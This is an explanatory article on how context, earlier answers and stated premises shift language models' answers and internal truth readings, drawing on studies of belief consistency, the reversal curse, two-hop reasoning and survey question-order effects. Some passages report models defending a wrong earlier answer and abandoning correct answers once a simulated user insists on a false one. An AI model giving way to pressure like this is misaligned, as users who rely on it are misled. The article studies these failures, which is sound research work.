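Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. They used a task it always got right, choosing the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question. It kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, some of which included advice supporting the error. The bias toward keeping an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model, which suggests that the bias depends on whose answer it appears to be.

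Earlier answers can also influence later ones regardless of how the questions are logically related. *CAPE* (2025) gave models personality tests and kept their earlier answers in the context. Models rated 38 pairs of similar items consistently, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but were less consistent on 73 opposed pairs, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A tendency to repeat the same rating would produce this pattern, because it makes similar items agree and opposed items conflict.

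### When consistency rises and accuracy falls

Even when commitment makes a model's answers consistent with each other, they may also be consistent with a mistake. The numbers in this table are invented. A model answers 100 triplets like the one about whales, in which the correct answer to all three questions is yes. It first answers each question in a fresh context, then answers each triplet in a single conversation that starts with the premise questions.

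| Invented numbers | Fresh contexts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets where the model accepts both premises | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, triplets where it accepts the target | 45 | 57 |
| Triplets where it denies a premise | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, triplets where it accepts the target | 32 | 12 |
| Violation rate | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% |
| Correct target answers | 77% | 69% |

The violation rate falls from 25% to 5%, but the model gets eight more target questions wrong. Seeing the premises together helped when the model accepted them. When it had wrongly denied one, for example by saying that whales aren't mammals, the error spread to the target, although logic didn't require this. The violation rate doesn't reflect these added errors because it covers only the 60 triplets in the first row. The tester can see both effects only by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong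 premise answers.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of consistency. In this field experiment, language models took a graduate economics exam. Adding a red-herring passage made the models less accurate but, on average, barely changed how often they repeated the same answer over five rounds, so measuring only repetition would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

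### The same content stated as a premise

A tester can state an answer to the premise question instead of asking it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) compared the two approaches using school maths problems that lacked a necessary fact. One version of the prompt asked about the missing fact, and the other stated an invented value for it. The table shows how often each model pointed out that the problem didn't contain the fact, and how often it gave an unsupported answer.

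| Model | Points out the gap: asked | Asserted | Unsupported answer: asked | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 86.7% | 48.7% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 39.3% | 22.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 27.3% |

All three models were more likely to point out the gap when the prompt included a question about it. On questions about short passages of text, Gemma showed the same difference, while the two Qwen models pointed out nearly every gap with or without that question.

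Two prompts can differ in their final question as well as in whether they raise the related question or state its answer. In Madiraju's example, one prompt asks how many settlements the Normans controlled. The other states that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants and asks for the total population, so only the second prompt requires the model to do arithmetic.

Madiraju's main experiment controls better for the effect of added text. Every prompt contained an unsupported premise introduced by "Given that", followed by the same question. In one problem, the premise was either that Jones sells each item for $3 or that Jones was born in Ohio. The model replied that the problem contained no financial information when given the birthplace, but multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42 when given the price. Across four models with up to 26 billion parameters, a premise that allowed a calculation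 made them 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out the missing information and 9 to 37 points more likely to answer. The birthplace also added text but had much less effect than the price, so added text can't be the explanation.

But "given that" usually invites a listener to suppose something, and if Jones charges $3, the correct answer is 42. Madiraju acknowledges this. The model therefore need not have come to believe anything about Jones's prices, and the same applies to a prompt that begins "Given that whales are fish". A tester could check whether the model had only supposed the premise by asking later in the same conversation whether whales are in fact fish.

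In a further test with Gemma-4-E2B, Madiraju either deleted a number from a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. Supposition is a less convincing explanation here because the model could have checked the wrong number against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion and 34.5% after a replacement. It worked out deleted numbers again but pointed out only about a third of the wrong ones.

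A model's tendency to accept a stated premise and its tendency to keep an earlier answer can have opposite effects. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma switched its answer after contrary advice 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time when it was visible. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice also moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, given the adviser's stated accuracy. So a stated premise may change a target answer more than the premise's credibility warrants, and the change may be smaller if the model can see its earlier answer.

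### Material that builds up over a conversation

Longer conversations combine several of these causes. Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them carry out a task, and asked again. In some tasks, another model debated them or tried to persuade them. In others, they read long documents or did research on the web. The researchers also measured behaviour by having the models choose an action that implied a stance. The table gives the share of answers and actions that changed in two models from 2025. The persuasion figures are for the technique that relied on giving information.

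| Task | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Argument seems to change answers more than exposure to a topic does, but part of the difference may come from the questions, which were about morals and safety in the first two tasks and about politics in the last two. The debates also make it hard to tell whether a model accepted an argument or was sticking to its side, since each model had to take a side and then had its own arguments in the context when it answered again.

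Geng and colleagues also varied the amount of material. During persuasion, stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. With conservative texts, more reading generally produced larger shifts, but with progressive texts the shifts typically came early. If length alone were responsible, the two kinds of text should have had similar effects. Unrelated documents of the same length would have been a more direct control.

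In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) removed parts of a conversation after it had changed a model's answer. They started with factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model accepted it, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again after different versions of the history. These are the results for 46 such conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

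| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing (fresh context) | 41 |

The third row is a useful control because the question was already in the conversation but unanswered. The result nearly matched the one in a fresh context, so the damage came from the rest of the history. The lower figure in the second row may be due to chance. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Dutta and colleagues tested in the same way, the differences between histories were too small to be reliable.

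Removing the full history removes both the user's pressure and the model's own false answer, so this comparison can't separate acceptance from commitment. A second experiment varied how the history presented the false claim. When the claim appeared as an assertion, along with the model's false answer, Llama and a Qwen model repeated it in 70 of 167 cases. When it appeared as an unverified quotation, they repeated it in 13. The explicit warning that the claim was unverified may have contributed as much to this drop as the quotation marks did.

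Asking a question in a fresh context can lose correct answers that depend on evidence from the conversation. When a model had reversed its answer, Dutta and colleagues tried asking the question again in two fresh contexts and keeping the answer only if both agreed. This reduced the false answers that had persisted from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction had been right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts also left out the evidence.

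### Naming the parts of an event

A prompt can also raise related possibilities by listing them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their *support theory*, every description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

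P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that A includes the cases A₁ and A₂ without mentioning them. In a later version of the theory,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Under the first inequality, naming the components of an event, which psychologists call *unpacking*, can raise its judged probability. As an invented example, suppose "death from illness" has a support of 6 and "death from any other cause" has 4, so the judged probability of illness is 0.6. If the description becomes "death from heart disease, cancer or another illness" and its support rises to 8, the probability becomes 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67, although the event is the same. Like a premise question, the longer description reminds people of something without telling them anything new. Under the second inequality, the probabilities of the components may add up to even more when people judge them one at a time.

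Li and colleagues looked for both patterns in Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14, which fits the theory, but Qwen's added up to 0.71, which does not. Neither system showed the unpacking effect, since neither gave more probability to "either Y or Z" than to "not X". This was not a strong test, because every question began with a paragraph defining all three labels, so "either Y or Z" could not remind the system of components the prompt had left out. A better test would omit the components from one prompt.

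Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, found a much larger discrepancy in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One model gave a probability of 0.98 to the option that placed a guitar to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged this option with another to make "upper left or bottom right", the probability fell to 0.31. Over 3,427 merged options, the smallest model's probability for the merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points below the sum of its parts, compared with 5.4 points for the largest model. In 31% of cases, the smallest model gave the merged option at least 5 points less than the likelier part, which coherent probabilities do not allow.

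Noh and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to give a whole less probability than the sum of its parts, but the cause is probably different. People may judge an illness too improbable because they don't think of every kind. That can't explain the models' answers, because the merged option names both positions. Noh and colleagues found that the average of the two parts predicted the merged option's strength better than their sum did, so the models seem to treat "A or B" as a blend of A and B.

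Random error is another explanation for parts that add up to too much. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, consider two theories of human judgement in which the underlying probabilities are coherent and the process of estimating them introduces the incoherence. In one of these, each item of evidence has a chance *d* of being misread, so an underlying probability *p* produces an average judgement of (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. For three exclusive possibilities that cover every case, the judgements sum to

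(1 − 2*d*) + 3*d* = 1 + *d*.

With *d* = 0.14, this gives 1.14, which matches Jev's total without any effect of unpacking. But the theory also implies that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to (1 − 2*d*) + 2*d* = 1 on average, and Jev's summed to 1.054. Error of this kind can therefore explain at most part of Jev's pattern.

### Why some researchers ask for beliefs and actions separately

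All these effects are a problem for researchers who want to compare what a model believes with what it does. Economists first encountered the problem in studying people, because asking people what they believe can change their later choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this contamination in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. To avoid it, they gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and a decision about the same patient in a separate one.

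They then tested whether the decision helped predict the true diagnosis after accounting for the stated probability. If the stated probability included everything the model used to decide, the decision should add no further information. It did add some, so the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

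Asking for the probability and the decision in one conversation could have hidden the mismatch between them. A model that has just written "0.2" has that number in its context when it decides, and commitment to the number may bring the decision into line with it. The researchers would then have measured agreement that their first question had produced. If they had asked for the decision first, the model might have chosen a probability that justified it.

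Another reason Smolin and Wilder keep answers separate is that their statistical model treats a language model's sixteen answers about a case as independent once its underlying belief is fixed. If the language model could see its earlier answers, they could directly influence later ones, and the researchers might mistake that influence for a shared belief.

Using separate contexts has drawbacks too. A mismatch between one stated probability and one decision may be just variation between runs, so the researcher has to repeat each request and compare the averages. Separate contexts also don't cover the common situation where a doctor asks an assistant for a probability and then for a recommendation. To predict the recommendation in that case, the researcher has to test the two questions together, in the doctor's order.

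## Why a model may know a fact and not use it

When a bare premise question changes a model's answer, the model may already have had the relevant fact and not used it the first time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that current models hold many such facts. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text before it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

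Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a fact as stored after one success and as not known after one failure. But even when the questions followed the order of the article, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

### Facts learned in one direction

One reason is that a model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and put each fact in 30 wordings that kept that order. They then asked about the facts in both directions.

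| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. GPT-3 failed completely on the reverse questions. When it had learned a fact with the name first, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training text.

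Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama 1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

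The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting the next token. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise", but not the other way round. More text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, with names left intact.

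Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden parts of facts about invented celebrities. This raised its accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 45.0%. Accuracy was zero when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. The model also seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. Given the difference between two of the model's internal representations, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The researchers note that this test could have missed a more complex link between the two directions.

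The effect is much smaller in current models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts when the question reversed the article's order, 9 percentage points less than in the original order. Written reasoning reduced the difference to 2 points. On multiple-choice questions, Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it, but a model can answer a multiple-choice question without using the reverse direction. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played.

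The same problem affects a tester who raises a premise question. Suppose the target question is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" If the tester omits the premise question, the model has to recall the fact in reverse and may fail. The obvious premise question is "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" If the model answers that first, the whole fact is in the conversation and reversing it should be easy. But the premise question also contains the answer to the target question, so the model could get the target right by repeating the only other name in the conversation. A fairer test would ask about the mothers of ten actors.

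The whale example doesn't depend on reversal, because "whales are mammals" and "mammals have hair" both run in the direction the target question needs.

### Facts learned in one format

Training text can also present the same fact in different languages or formats. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) uses *compartmentalization* to mean a model's failure to combine what it learns from these versions.

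To study an extreme case, researchers trained models on web text with up to eight copies of the vocabulary. The word "apple", for example, had a different code number in each copy, and each passage used only one copy. The copies had the same grammar and described the same world, so a model could in principle have learned everything once. But training became less efficient with each added copy. To reach the same prediction error, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one. Models with more copies also ended up with higher error, at sizes from about 1 million to about 1 billion parameters.

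The models were able to share what they learned between vocabularies. When matching words started training with identical internal values, the disadvantage of having two vocabularies disappeared. Showing the models the same passage in both vocabularies taught them to translate between the copies almost perfectly, but in most conditions it didn't make them better at predicting ordinary text. A model can therefore convert one format into another without using what it learned in one when it works in the other.

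A second experiment used formats closer to those in a belief test. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about them as biographies, questions and answers, or both. They then measured how well a model with 35 million parameters could complete the biographies.

| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, each with its own vocabulary | 51.5% |
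| Both formats, with one shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models trained on questions and answers recalled nearly all the facts in that format. If a model had stored each fact once and used it in both formats, adding the questions should have done little harm. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats competed for space in the model. But they used a very small model and chose the number of people to fill it, and they say compartmentalization may disappear in larger models.

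There is some evidence that a model's recall of a fact still depends partly on context. The models Calderon and colleagues tested could often supply a fact in the middle of an article but not in reply to a question. But rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of the 13 models, so current models don't seem to depend on exact wording.

If format is the obstacle, posing a premise question may not help much, because it has the same unhelpful format as the target question. But once the model has answered it, the fact is in the conversation, and how the model learned it should matter less. A tester could check whether format is the obstacle by replacing the premise questions with the opening of an encyclopedia article about whales that doesn't mention mammals or hair. If that helped more than the premise questions, format would be the better explanation. The format explanation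 resembles Bendaña and Mandelbaum's proposal that people store beliefs by the setting in which they learned them.

### Two facts in one step

A model may be able to recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a *two-hop question*, and Lennon is its *bridge entity*. The whale question has the same structure, with "mammal" as the bridge.

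The *compositionality gap* is how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers both of the single-hop questions correctly. It is in effect a violation rate limited to cases where the model answers the premise questions correctly.

A model produces each token by passing information through a series of layers in a fixed order, a process called a *forward pass*. To answer immediately, it must find Lennon in an early enough layer to leave later layers for finding Ono. If it found Lennon in layer 20 but could look up his spouse only in layer 10, it could not find Ono in that pass. When the model writes "John Lennon" first, the name becomes part of the text, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer.

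Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the single facts and on worked two-hop questions about some of the people, and kept the questions about the others for testing. All four models learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

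The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts, and it still failed. They suggest that the model learns to represent Hay as a word to produce, and that it can't use this representation to look up another fact.

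In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a similar explanation in a small eight-layer model. They taught it two groups of single facts but used only one group in the two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact came from the group used in two-hop training. For single-hop questions, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word, so the upper layers never learned to look up facts that appeared only in those questions. Running information through the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

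Training a model to combine some facts may not help it combine others. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), small models learned facts about 100,000 invented people and could recall 97% of them, but they answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy to as much as 76% for those people, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues think the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

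### How far current models have overcome this

The results for invented facts may understate what models can do with facts they learned in their original training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala. The model could sometimes answer questions that combined one of these with a real fact from its original training, such as who created that person's favourite language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it had both facts for roughly 64% of the questions, but it answered about 20% correctly. This shows that the model can combine facts in one forward pass but often doesn't.

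Testing a model with questions about real facts can also overstate its ability to combine those facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because that phrase often appears near her name, without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

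*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions that make this shortcut unlikely, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

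These figures cover all the questions, so some errors may come from the model not knowing one of the facts needed. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to make it answer immediately. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and models released later in 2026 may do better again.

The prompts for Claude and Gemini also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without this filler, Gemini's two-hop accuracy was 46% and Claude's was 17%. Repeating the question helped about as much as adding the filler. A tester who raises premise questions therefore needs the filler control here too.

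Models can also fail to use facts that are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about a birth year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, couldn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although some reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else. But Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the material.

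Raising a premise question can make the task easier in different ways, depending on how the tester words it.

| What comes before the target question | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Find Lennon, then find Ono |
| "Who performed *Imagine*?", unanswered | Find Lennon, then find Ono |
| "Did John Lennon perform *Imagine*?", unanswered | Confirm that Lennon is the performer, then find Ono |
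| The model's own answer, "John Lennon" | Find Ono |

Both premise questions about whales name the bridge, "mammal", so they should help even if the model doesn't answer them. If a tester asked "What kind of animal is a whale?" instead, the model would have to supply the bridge itself. If it answered "a fish", it would start the second hop with the wrong bridge.

A model that reasons before it answers can write down the bridge itself, so raising the premise question should make less difference. But finding the bridge is probably not the main reason reasoning helps with factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled complex than on simple ones. However, fewer than a fifth of their questions were complex, which is too few to rule out a difference.

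### Internal signs of truth that depend on context

The explanations so far concern how a model finds and combines facts. The context may also change how the model internally represents whether a statement is true.

For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

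p(**x**) = σ(**θ** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Here **x** is the activation and **θ** is the list of weights. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The weights are then (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1). If a new statement has the activation (2.5, 4), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.5, 3). The total is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives the statement a 73% probability of being true. Researchers call **θ** a *belief direction* because moving an activation along it raises or lowers that probability.

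*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how context affects these readings in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, the model saw a school science question, one or more premises and a proposed answer. One question was whether New York's shortest day is in December or June, and one of its premises was that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The prompt labelled each premise correct or incorrect. The table gives the average probability that a probe on Llama 2 7B assigned to the proposed answer.

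| Premises | Prompt calls them | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the answer | Correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Support the answer | Incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Contradict the answer | Incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradict the answer | Correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The supported answers were also the right ones, so a model that ignored the premises could still have rated them higher. Comparing the ratings when the same premises were called correct and when they were called incorrect shows the effect of context more clearly. For supported answers, the difference was 0.19 with one probe and 0.32 with the other.

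Irrelevant context also changed the readings. With the probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise moved the probability about 90% as much as the relevant premise did, and a string of random characters moved it about as much as the relevant premise. With the probe trained with premises, both moved it a little over half as much as the relevant premise. These figures measure only the size of the change, so irrelevant text may not have pushed the readings consistently towards true or false.

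Schouten and colleagues then moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise towards "false" along the belief direction. They read the probability of the proposed answer from the same direction, not from the model's output. The probability of supported answers fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and that of contradicted answers rose. How the model represents a premise therefore has a modest influence on how it represents the conclusion.

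A probe may also pick up something other than the model's belief, such as how commonly people believe a statement. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) connects larger models' internal representations to their output. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B prompts that stated a false answer, such as that New York is the capital of France. While a model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something, and counted how often the description mentioned Paris or New York. False claims in the original prompt changed the relative frequency of the two answers. When the researchers strengthened the representation of one answer, the model's final answer switched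 to it in 66.7–85.4% of cases. But they changed the representation of the answer itself, so this doesn't show that changing a premise would also change the conclusion.

Neither study posed premise questions without answers. When the tester omits the premise questions, a probe's reading of the activation for "whales have hair" depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. Posing the questions may change the reading even if the model infers nothing from them, since unrelated text can also change it. If the model first answers that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, the reading should move towards true. A wrong answer could move it towards false, perhaps further in models trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of OLMo's instruction-trained version, the readings depended more on the prompt's claim about a premise, even when this conflicted with the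 model's own rating of the premise.

The control with two unrelated questions would also help here. If only the premise questions consistently moved the reading towards true, the model would probably be using the facts they brought up.

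## Question order in surveys of people and of models

The questions in Sommer and Lombrozo's triplets are logically connected, so one pattern of answers is inconsistent whichever question comes first. Survey researchers mostly deal with questions that only share a topic, such as whether each of two politicians is honest. Any combination of answers to those questions is logically consistent, but reversing their order may still change the answers. Such a change is called a *question order effect*.

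On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought that Bill Clinton, then the US president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of his vice-president, Al Gore. Half got the Clinton question first and half the Gore question. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the share who said yes.

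| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore leads by 18 points in answers to the question each person was asked first but by only 3 points in answers to the question asked second, and the data don't show which gap is the real one.

### Assimilation and contrast

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* distinguishes two main kinds of order effect. *Assimilation effects* bring the answers to two questions closer together, as in the Clinton and Gore poll, while *contrast effects* push them further apart.

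Pew found assimilation in November 2008, just after Barack Obama's election. After being asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, 81% of people said Republican leaders should work with Obama, compared with 66% when the question about Republican leaders came first. Presumably some people who had just said one party should cooperate felt they should say the same of the other.

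In an example of contrast from October 2003, support for legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples was 45% when a question about same-sex marriage came first and 37% when it did not. Answers about marriage hardly depended on the order. Gallup also found contrast in March 1995, when it asked whether Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were honest. Among people who answered yes or no, 48% called Gingrich honest when his name came first and 41% when it came after Dole's. Dole's rating was slightly higher when his name came second, at 71% rather than 69%, so the gap between the two men widened.

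Contrast can also arise when an earlier question changes how people read a later one. People who have just rated their marriage tend to leave it out when they rate their overall happiness, because they don't want to repeat themselves. They are therefore answering a narrower question than people who were asked about overall happiness first.

Some order effects fit neither description. In a 1996 poll, Gallup asked people whether many white people dislike black people and whether many black people dislike white people. People were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to say yes to each question when it came second, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed.

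### The QQ equality

These examples suggest that question order can shift answers in almost any direction. Wang and Busemeyer looked at pairs of answers and found a regularity in these examples. The next table covers only the people who answered yes or no to both questions about Clinton and Gore, so its rates differ somewhat from the published ones.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
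| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was 0.0447 + 0.1767 = 0.221 when Clinton came first and 0.0255 + 0.1991 = 0.225 when Gore came first. Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men and lowered the share who trusted neither by nearly the same amount.

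The *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question") is the statement that the chance of two different answers is the same in both orders. For questions A and B, the departure from it is

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first),

and the equality says that q = 0. In this poll q is −0.003. Probability theory doesn't require this result, since the two orders are separate experiments on separate people. If each person's answers came from one fixed joint distribution, q would be zero, but there would be no order effects either. What needs explaining is a zero q alongside answers that change.

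One poll is weak evidence for such a rule. With about 440 people in each group, sampling error alone could move q by 0.05 in either direction. Wang, Solloway and colleagues, in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, therefore tested the equality on 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments, and found that it held approximately. In the 66 surveys from Pew, order effects were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0004), but departures from the equality were not (p = 0.46). The selection of Pew surveys was unbiased because it included every one from the previous decade in which the order of two questions varied.

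However, most of the 72 datasets couldn't have shown a large violation, because q can't exceed the order effect as Wang and colleagues measure it, and only 17 datasets had an order effect above 0.10. The best evidence for the equality is that q stayed small in those 17 too. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, add that the equality doesn't appear to hold when other questions come between the two.

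It also fails when the interviewer supplies information. In 1999 Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and told people before each question why that player was banned. A person's two answers differed in 34% of cases when the Rose question came first and in 19% when the Jackson question did. Wang and Busemeyer say their theory predicts this failure because it assumes that only the earlier question and its answer affect the later one. A tester who puts a passage of facts between two questions to a language model breaks the same assumption.

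### A quantum model and a simpler one

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. They represent a person's beliefs as an arrow of length one. "Yes" and "no" to the Clinton question are two axes at right angles, and "yes" and "no" to the Gore question are another such pair, rotated from the first by some angle. The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Answering the first question moves the arrow onto the chosen axis, so the person's beliefs have changed before the second question is asked.

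In their example, the arrow gives a yes to Clinton a chance of 0.70 and a yes to Gore 0.96, and the two "yes" axes are 45 degrees apart. Whatever the first answer is, the arrow then lies 45 degrees from both answers to the other question, each of which has a chance of 0.5. The chance of two different answers is

0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.5 with Clinton first, and

0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.5 with Gore first.

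The two are equal because the angle from one axis to another is the same in both directions. Modeling the real poll requires more than two dimensions. With only two, people would be as likely to switch after a yes as after a no, but 8% of those who trusted Clinton went on to distrust Gore, while 38% of those who distrusted Clinton went on to trust him. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality holds with any number of dimensions.

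A process with nothing quantum about it satisfies the equality too. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, analyses a model called *symmetric repetition*. A respondent answers the first question, and then with probability *r* simply repeats that answer to the second. Otherwise they answer the second question as if it had come first. Let *u* be the chance of a yes to Clinton when he comes first, and *v* the same for Gore. The two answers can differ only if the respondent doesn't repeat, so with Clinton first the chance of different answers is

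(1 − *r*) × [*u*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *u*)*v*].

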